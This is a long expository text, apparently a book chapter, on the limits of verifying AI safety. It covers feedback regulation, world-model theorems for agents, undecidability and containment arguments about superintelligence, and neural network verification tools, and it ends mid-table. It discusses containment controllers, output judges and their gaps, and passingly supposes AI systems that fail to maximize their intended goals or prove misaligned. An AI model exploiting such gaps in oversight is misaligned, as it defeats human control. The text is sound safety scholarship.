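Some invariants hold even in Peters's coin-toss gamble, where the average is misleading. Each toss multiplies the player's wealth by a positive number, so it never reaches zero. After n rounds, it is at most 1.5ⁿ times what she started with.

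A system's changing makeup and its dependence on context hinder verification more than chaos does, because they can have the same effect as the change from 4 to 4.1. Markets are a hard case because traders look for regularities and remove them by trading on them. For a driverless car, the scooter that nobody had seen during training is a greater threat than air turbulence. Turbulence shifts the car's path unpredictably, but only by millimeters, whereas the scooter may be faster than anything the engineers allowed for.

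### Holding a limit by feedback

Engineers often keep a system within limits by measuring and correcting it. An autopilot does this with an aircraft's heading, and a thermostat does it with a room's temperature.

Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature once a minute and turns the heater on whenever the reading is below 20 °C. The room never cools by more than 0.2 degrees a minute with the heater off, and never cools at all with it on. If the room starts at 20 degrees, we can prove that no reading will ever be below 19.8 without forecasting the weather or who will open the door. After a reading of 20 or more, the room can lose at most 0.2 degrees before the next reading, and after a lower one, the heater keeps it from cooling further.

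The same method works for the logistic map with the factor 4.1. The next value exceeds 1 only if x is between about 0.422 and 0.578. If a controller subtracts 0.05 from the next value whenever its reading of x is between 0.4 and 0.6, x stays between 0 and 1 forever, even if every reading is wrong by up to 0.02. An initial error of that size would ruin a forecast within about six steps. The controller still works because it takes a new reading at each step, so errors in old readings don't grow.

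*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of control in general terms. The definition starts with a "good set" of acceptable states of the machine and its environment together, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The machine is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside. Being in that subset is an invariant. The starting state matters because a system can begin in the good set and still drift out. With the factor 4.1 and no controller, x stays at 31/41 (about 0.756) forever if it starts exactly there, but almost every other starting point eventually leads out of the interval.

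Feedback corrects an error only after it has occurred, which can be too late for safety. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Roger Conant, an engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), use a cow as an example. If the cow's blood cools, a center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby consider correction after the error inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. A variation of 0.2 degrees is harmless in a room, but a car approaching a child has to react to the cause of an error before the error occurs, because the first error may be the accident.

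Even then it may not need to look far ahead. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss automatic emergency braking, which new passenger cars in the United States must have by September 2029. It uses a simple sensor such as radar and a rule that engineers derive from the physics of the vehicle. They think engineers can give strong assurance for such a device under narrow conditions, for example "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". But the device guards only against forward collisions, and they admit that it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

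### How many responses a regulator needs

The controller for the logistic map also stops working if the factor rises to 4.3. From 0.5 the next value would be 1.075, and subtracting 0.05 still leaves 1.025. A regulator needs enough strength for the disturbances it meets, and Ashby's law of requisite variety says that it also needs enough different responses. In the form that *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives,

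V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses and V(E) that of the results. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as thick walls do for a room. Variety here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Suppose there are eight disturbances, each of which calls for a different response, and the regulator has two responses. With no buffering, 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety remain, which means at least four different results. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby connects the law with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

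Nobody can list every disturbance in an open world, but disturbances that call for the same response count as one. A car can brake for a child, a dog or an unfamiliar scooter, and a thermostat turns on the heater whatever caused the cold. A coarse requirement therefore needs far less variety than a detailed one. The danger is a disturbance that gets the usual response but needs a different one. For example, a car that stops for anything unusual is safe on most streets, but not on a level crossing when a train is coming.

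### What the good regulator theorem proves

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If that were right, every machine that controlled a street well would contain a model of the street, and engineers could hope to find that model and check it.

In the theorem, a system produces events S with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds with events R, and the two together determine the outcome Z. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the entropy

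H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

small. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose that the regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by favoring whichever outcome was already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never does this. If several responses to an event lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. So the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, and in mathematical terms its response is a function of the system's state.

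Conant and Ashby call such a function a model, but they say regulators that are not models may be just as successful, though "unnecessarily complex". A larger problem is that a constant function qualifies, so a device that always does the same thing can count as a model of whatever it controls. The measure of success is also odd, because lower entropy counts as better and a heating system that lets the pipes freeze every night has an entropy of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the theorem for the claim that any system interacting with the world must have a predictive model of the relevant parts of it, but the theorem does not prove this.

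John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that the proof also lets the regulator see the state of the system perfectly. His repair gives the regulator imperfect information, in two installments. It must decide what to keep from the first before the second arrives. Wentworth then needs four conditions:

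1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, given what it knows.
2. Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it.
3. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can set many different tasks, enough that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would change the best decision in at least one of them.

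Under these conditions, the regulator stores the equivalent of the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after the first installment, which deserves to be called a model. Similarly, a taxi driver who must take any passenger anywhere has to remember the street plan, rather than the single route that would be enough if she only went to the airport, because she doesn't know which part she will need.

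Virgo and colleagues instead prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it receives new input. These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so by their theorem it has a model, which is the unchanging belief that the door is in one of the positions it should be in. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence. Only a model like the detective's would be worth extracting from a machine. The doorstop also shows that a device can enforce a limit in an unpredictable household without representing the household.

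### Why general agents must contain a model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind go further, because they concern agents that do well at many things. In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including simulators and video generators, but the term has a specific meaning in both theorems.

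Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent's regret stays small under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts (changes in the environment), its policy determines an approximate causal model. Regret is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible, and a causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, with the probabilities. When regret is small, the model's errors are at most proportional to it. Richens and Everitt recover the model by gradually changing the environment and observing where the agent's best decision flips.

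Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decisions do not affect the environment. The second assumption does not hold for most driving, though Richens and Everitt expect that a later proof can drop it. The shifts are changes to variables on a fixed list. Landgrebe and Smith think modeling fails when the list itself changes, and Richens and Everitt say that such a change does not fit naturally into their framework.

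Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let the agent act on its environment. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state fully and has at least two actions. The probabilities P of moving from one state to another under each action never change. The agent receives goals with up to n stages, and for each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From its choices alone, an outsider can then compute an estimate P̂ of each probability with an error of at most

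√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a delivery robot can climb a certain curb with probability 0.7. We ask it to attempt the curb ten times and let it choose between two goals, succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. Each goal requires a different first action. An ideal robot chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or less and switches at 7. We can infer from the switch that its chance of climbing the curb is roughly 0.7, without looking inside the robot.

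For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, estimating the probability to within 0.1 takes goals with 51 stages, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 5,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only one-step goals doesn't need to contain a model, which is like the taxi driver's case. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

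*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. But the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may reach one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

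### A dilemma, and where it leaks

These theorems suggest a reply to the fear of a capable AI in a world that nobody can model. If the AI reliably reaches many distant goals in some part of the world, it has learned a model of that part, which engineers might extract and use to check the AI. If nothing can model that part, the AI will not reliably reach such goals there. Richens and colleagues nearly draw this conclusion when they say that the openness and complexity of real systems limit what anyone can learn about them, and that nothing guarantees an agent will succeed at long tasks where learning a model is infeasible.

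The reply somewhat weakens the idea that a machine could carry out a long, complex plan in surroundings that can't be modeled at all, but it has several gaps as a general reassurance.

The theorems assume a fixed list of states or variables, and the 2025 theorem also assumes fixed probabilities. A street as Landgrebe and Smith describe it has neither. At best, parts of it may stay the same for a while. Conant and Ashby made a similar allowance when they said a slowly changing system needs a model that changes with it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adapts the idea to a world too big for any agent to master. An agent is then competent only in some parts of that world, and tests on a small set of goals can certify some of the transitions in its implied model. Elsewhere, an outsider can learn less from the agent's behavior, and the model that behavior seems to imply may be wrong.

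Extraction is also much harder in practice than in theory. The experiment with 20 states involved at most 2,000 probabilities, but nobody can write down the corresponding list for a street. Looking inside the system may be no easier. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that language models have no explicit world model, though they allow that implicit ones may emerge. Richens and Everitt describe evidence that they do. A network that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. But an Othello board is a small world, and in agents built on language models, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the pieces of a world model are usually scattered over prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect.

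Rare events are a more serious gap. A transition such as a particular kind of accident might have a probability of one in a million. For a perfect agent with 51-stage goals, the formula above allows an error of two in ten thousand, which is 200 times that probability. The agent can do very well without having learned about the accident, so a model extracted from it may leave the accident out. An extracted model is likely to be more accurate about everyday events than about the rare ones that safety engineers worry about most.

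The agent's model may also leave out parts of the environment that don't affect its score. The causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the variables that influence the agent's measure of success. If a delivery robot's score depends only on parcels and time, the theorem does not imply that the robot has learned anything about the flower beds it drives through.

Finally, an agent that fails at its goal can still do harm. The theorems measure how often an agent succeeds, not what happens when it fails. A car that misreads a street at 100 kilometers an hour is still moving at that speed. An agent also doesn't need to understand the logistic map to raise its factor from 4 to 4.1. A trading program might have an excellent model of how to sell large blocks of shares, but no model of how those sales affect banks that hold the same shares as security for loans.

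The dilemma applies to achieving long-range goals, but not to limiting harm. Even when nobody can check a model of the surroundings, engineers can limit what the machine can do. A trading program that can only buy shares with the cash in its account cannot lose more than that cash, whatever the market does. This limit protects the owner, but not other people in the market.

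## Does computability theory rule out proving an AI safe?

Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, seems to cast doubt even on proofs that need no model of a program's surroundings, such as a proof that a trading program will never spend more than the cash in its account. Several researchers have concluded from the theory's central results that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe.

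### The halting problem

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable starts by supposing that there is a checker, H, that can tell for every program and input whether the program will stop on that input. A program is a piece of text, so one program can be the input to another. We can use H to build a program, D, that takes the text of any program P and does the following.

1. It runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input.
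2. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

Now we give D its own text. If H outputs "stops" for D, then D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", then D stops. H is wrong either way. A different checker may be right about this D, but it will be wrong about the program built from it in the same way, so no checker can be right about every program.

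Halting questions can be very hard even for short programs. A short program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, and stop if it finds one where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that none exists, but nobody could have said for certain whether the program would stop until Andrew Wiles proved him right in 1994. A working H would have settled the question without any number theory.

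We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but if it never stops, we can't confirm that by waiting.

### From halting to harm

Suppose a car's computer contains this program, where M is any other program and w is any input for it.

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Disable the brakes.

The program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w. No checker can therefore decide for every program whether it ever disables the brakes, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. If M is the Fermat search, the car is safe, but proving that relies on Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A simulation could reveal that a program is unsafe, but however long it ran, it could not confirm that this one is safe.

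Henry Gordon Rice generalized this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, the property is undecidable. To see why, take a program that never outputs anything, and suppose that it lacks the property. Choose some program q that has it. Then write a program that first runs M on w and afterward behaves exactly like q. If M stops, the new program has the property, and if M runs forever, it never outputs anything and so lacks the property. Deciding the property would again mean deciding whether M stops. (If the silent program has the property, we choose a q that lacks it.)

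So no general method can decide whether a program accepts only one password, or whether two programs always give the same answers. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, or about its first few steps.

### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than people. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R will harm humans when its input D is the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if the answer is yes and otherwise lets it run. They use a two-step program like the one above to prove that Harm is undecidable. Then they assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They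 conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

They think formal verification does not help because it works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They allow for approximate methods, whose error rate can be arbitrarily small but never zero. They also point out that people run billions of programs without proof that a phone app will not start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical confidence extends to a superintelligence. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the halting problem, together with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways.

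The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but their definition of containment is very demanding. In verification terms, the controller must be both sound, meaning that it stops every harmful program, and complete, meaning that it lets every harmless one run. A controller that rejects every program containing the harmful operation is sound but not complete, because it also rejects some harmless programs, such as the one with the Fermat search. Another controller could let the program run and block the harmful operation whenever it comes up, which requires no prediction.

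Both controllers work only because the proof treats harm as a labeled instruction. On a street, no steering command can be labeled harmful in advance, because the command that avoids one child may hit another. Whether a command causes harm depends on the surroundings, which the theorem does not address.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts that no procedure can check every program but points out that engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers can write code with verification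 in mind, and that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to argue that a superintelligence would be hard to check, but the example also shows how much can be proved. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple computer that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. For programs with five internal states, the record holder in 2021 wrote 4,098 symbols and stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About forty other programs remained that nobody had proved to run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence would be even harder to check because it is vastly more complicated. But mathematicians had already dealt with all except those forty or so of about 17 trillion five-state programs, and in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the rest with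 a computer-checked proof. Six-state programs are much harder, with a record that already exceeded 10^36,534 steps by 2021, and no single method works for programs of every size.

CSER's reply also has a limit, because even a single program can be safe yet impossible to prove safe in a given formal system. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in such a system and disables a car's brakes if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program is safe. But Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so this system cannot prove the program safe, though a stronger one can. Nobody would write such a program by accident, so this limit matters little to carmakers.

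Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the point about particular programs, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but they follow some logic in choosing which ones.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, are less reassured. They agree that the theorem does not rule out safe AI, just as a similar theorem about calculators does not rule out reliable ones. But they place the burden of proof on whoever calls a system safe. They say that, strictly speaking, nobody can meet that burden for a system that can run every program, which includes language models with external memory. Engineers would have to show that they can build highly intelligent systems without this ability,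 and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no promising way to do it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the burden of proof, but the condition is too strict. Imagine a general-purpose computer whose only output is a lamp. It can run any program, and no method can decide for every program whether the lamp will ever light up. We can still prove that the computer will never open the garage door, because it isn't connected to the door. Undecidability matters only if the harm depends on how an arbitrary computation turns out, as they note elsewhere in the essay. The harm does depend on this for many of today's AI agents, which write programs and run them on computers with access to files, email and payments. CSER's suggestion therefore describes a restriction that the agents' makers have mostly chosen not to impose.

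### What a program computes and how it runs

Another reply is based on the fact that Rice's theorem doesn't cover how a program arrives at its output. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls a trait semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem extends to semantic traits. But a trait that includes a limit on running time is syntactic, because useless loops can slow a program down without changing what it computes.

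Alfonseca and colleagues also applied Rice's theorem to intelligence and concluded that people might be unable to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, replies that the theorem does not apply because intelligence seems to depend partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, few people would have called it intelligent, however good its answers were.

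The same is true of safety in physical machines. A program that gives the right braking command five seconds late computes the same function as one that gives it at once, but only the faster one is safe in a car.

Fox removes one argument for undecidability but doesn't show that anything is decidable, and acknowledges that some syntactic traits are undecidable too. For instance, "stops on every input and has an even number of instructions" is syntactic, but anyone who could decide it could also decide which programs always stop, by adding an idle instruction to any program with an odd number. The undecidability in the example of the program that disables the brakes also follows directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem.

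A time limit helps more when it is part of the requirement. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever disable the brakes, but we can check whether a program does so in its first thousand steps on a given input by simulating those steps.

### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check arbitrary AIs. They propose that engineers instead start with a finite set of parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method can produce an unlimited number of provably safe systems, but it excludes others that may be equally safe.

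Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop within a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If the input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L possible inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable for that input. For 32 bits, this means about 4.3 billion trials, which a computer can finish quickly. For 64 bits, a computer making a billion trials a second would need about 585 years. A 100-by-100-pixel grayscale image, at 8 bits a pixel, has 80,000 bits, and the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

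Their more practical proposal is to keep the judge running alongside the network. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a fixed output that the judge accepts. Every output then meets the judge's standard, whatever the network computes, so nobody has to examine the network. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. For a driverless car, it would have to decide from the camera images whether a given turn of the wheel is acceptable. The substitute output is also a problem, because even braking is not always safe.

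An AI agent adds a further difficulty, because it calls a network again and again. Each call ends, but the loop may not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. A counter is the safer device. The cost function makes an agent stop only if the agent really does maximize U, and whether a trained system maximizes what its makers intended is one of the things they need to verify. And a judge that looks at one output at a time may approve a thousand small sales of shares that together cause a crash.

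Stopping is also not enough to make safety decidable. A program may stop on every input and still do harm on one out of infinitely many, and no general method will find that input. Safety becomes decidable when the inputs are limited too. Melo and colleagues add that even when the question is decidable, a system that always stops may turn out to be misaligned.

### Decidable in principle, intractable in practice

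Real computers have finite memory, so every halting question about them is decidable. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore simulate it for that long and report whether it stopped.

To check a computer with m bits of memory, the checker needs only about twice that much, m bits for the simulation and m bits to count the steps, although Melo and colleagues suggest that it would have to be a much larger computer. The obstacle is time, because for a memory of one million bits, far less than a phone has, the number of steps has about 301,000 digits.

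A problem is tractable, and belongs to the class P, if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but most computer scientists believe no such method exists. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

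Deciding whether any input makes a neural network break a given requirement is NP-complete for a common type of network and simple requirements. Each unit in these networks passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A single bad input is a short proof that the network can break the requirement. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that the opposite question, whether a system is safe, is coNP-complete, so a safe system may have no short proof of its safety.

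These results concern the worst case. No method is likely to be fast for every network and every requirement, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, illustrates intractability with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about three billion billion years. Yet it is easy to prove that a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, because every bishop move preserves the color of its square. This property, called an invariant, holds in all 10⁴⁴ positions, and proving it doesn't require checking them one by one.

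### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines these limits into a trilemma. She argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once if the requirement covers an unlimited range of inputs, although any two are possible. Having only two of these properties can be of little use, since a verifier that approves everything is complete and tractable, and one that rejects everything is sound and tractable.

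Agarwal gives two reasons. One is that verification is NP-hard for ordinary networks and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. She notes that language models in use have limited context and precision, so they are not strictly in the second group, and the relevant obstacle for them is NP-hardness.

The other reason is statistical, and she explains it with a very small AI that has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. For an input x in the same range, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 percent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those values. A tester who tries nothing in that gap sees the same outputs from both, and a sound tester must then reject both, including the aligned one. After n trials, at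 least one untested gap is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. If the line between aligned and misaligned falls in the middle of that gap, a sound tester wrongly rejects every aligned system in an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who knows the requirement can separate the two systems with a single trial, at x = 0.05. Agarwal's general proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs, so it limits black-box testing but not verifiers that read the parameters. She believes that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equaled NP. But then a verifier that read the parameters could be sound, complete and tractable for the networks and simple requirements in the NP-completeness result. If her short proof covered such verifiers, it would also prove that P and NP differ, which is a famous open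 problem.

The barrier to proving safety is real for truly black-box systems. If a tester knows nothing about how a system works, no finite number of trials can rule out an exception in an untested case.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 units and two inputs, which should output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. She used a sound method that calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. It certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64 percent or more. She presents this as the statistical gap, but the method reads the parameters and covers infinitely many inputs at a time, so a shortage of trials cannot explain the inconclusive results. The calculated limits become too loose for large boxes. For a network this small, a computer can find the exact answer almost instantly.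 The 32 units divide the plane along at most 32 lines, into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. The output varies linearly within each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and the computer only needs to check the corners.

The trilemma is most useful for deciding what to ask of people who make safety claims. Agarwal asks them to state which of the three properties they have given up, what their guarantee still covers and what it leaves out.

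### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita, of the University Jaume I in Spain, grants that engineers may verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can extend a safety certificate to a system that changes itself. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Using Rice's theorem, he proves that no algorithm can decide which programs keep the same status under this rule, either safe both before and after the change or unsafe both times. He concludes that only a system that no longer changes what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

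The theorem assumes a rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that if two programs compute the same function before the rule is applied, they still match afterward. This second assumption is strong for neural networks, because two networks with different parameters may give identical outputs but behave differently after further training.

A larger problem is that the conclusion does not follow, as his own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule changes each program so that it answers at most for the input 0. No changed program is safe, so if we know that the present version is safe, we also know that the next one will not be. The property in the theorem is still undecidable, but only because nobody can decide in general whether the present version is safe.

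Other rules of self-modification do make it undecidable whether a program known to be safe will stay safe. For example, a rule might read a number from the old program, treat it as the code of a third program, run that program and disable the brakes if it stops. So no checker can handle every rule, but engineers can choose which rule a system uses. Suppose a delivery robot can rewrite its route planner as often as it likes, but cannot alter a separate device that keeps it below 6 kilometers an hour. The speed limit then holds after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the rule in this way avoids his theorem but removes some capacity for self-improvement.

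Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard formal language for "all" and "some", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. For any program, we can write a statement that describes a complete run ending in a stop. Some finite structure fits that description if and only if the program stops, so the halting problem arises even when we consider only finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that limiting AI to finite machines does not help, because a safety guarantee would have to hold for all possible finite hardware.

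But "all" here includes machines of every size. His own corollary allows an exhaustive check of any one finite structure, and therefore of all structures up to a given size, because there are only finitely many. A car's maker knows how much memory the car has, so it can set such a limit. Even for machines of unlimited size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem excludes only a general method, not proofs about particular systems. For example, the proof that the logistic map stays between 0 and 1 covers any number of steps.

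Most of these results forbid a general method and leave particular proofs alone, as the table sets out.

| Result | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | A checker that is right about every program | Proofs about particular programs |
| Rice's theorem | A checker that decides, for every program, a property of what it computes | Checks of a program's text or first steps; sound checkers that reject some safe programs |
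| Alfonseca and colleagues on containment | A controller that stops every harmful program and no harmless one | Overcautious controllers; blocking a known harmful operation when it comes up |
| NP-completeness and PSPACE-hardness | Very probably, any method that is exact and fast in every case | Exact answers for small or convenient systems; invariants |
| Agarwal on statistics | Certainty about a black box from a finite number of trials | Proofs that use the parameters or the code |
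| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | A general method for statements about finite machines of every size | Checking one finite machine, or all those up to a given size |
| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | A checker that decides, for every program, whether a rule that can destroy safety leaves its status unchanged | Self-modification that cannot alter the part that enforces a limit |

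## What can be proved about a neural network, and what does the proof leave out?

The impossibility results leave room for proofs about particular programs, including particular neural networks. A network small enough to check by hand shows how such proofs work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.2, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0, so y is 0.5. Suppose the specification is that y must never exceed 1.5. We cannot prove this by trying every input, because there are infinitely many.

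Interval arithmetic handles the whole range of inputs at once. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so h₁ is between 0 and 1, and so is h₂. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is true but too weak to prove the limit of 1.5.

The limit is loose because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1 at the same time, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. We can rule this out by splitting the problem into two cases. When x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. When x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and this limit can't be lowered because y equals 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

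Interval arithmetic is sound, because the upper bound it gives is never below the true maximum. It is incomplete, because it cannot prove that this network meets the limit of 1.5, although the network does. Splitting into cases is both sound and complete, but each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. Exact methods can therefore take exponentially long, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

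Most of the leading tools start with something between the two methods, which replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. If z stands for x₁ − x₂, then

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The z cancels because the lines bound both units in terms of the same difference. This proves the exact limit without splitting the range of z, but for most networks the lines prove only a looser limit. For example, the true maximum of ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.5) is 0.5, but the best limit that such lines can prove is 0.75. A tool can then split the range of z into parts and calculate tighter lines for each. This strategy, called branch and bound, splits only where the limits are too loose, so it often avoids checking most of the possible cases.

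The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical alternative, replacing a network with a near copy that interval arithmetic can handle. But constructing the copy is likely to take exponential effort, so this approach moves the difficulty from verification to construction.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to networks with ReLUs. It decides whether a unit is on or off only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which uses 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories, such as a sharp left turn. One requirement was that a network must never give "clear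 of conflict" the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how much the tools have improved since then. Checking ten requirements on the ACAS Xu networks gives 186 cases. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In July 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the requirement holds in 139 cases and found inputs that violate it in the other 47.

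Thirteen tools took part in the main competition, which had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the cases by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table gives its results for some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
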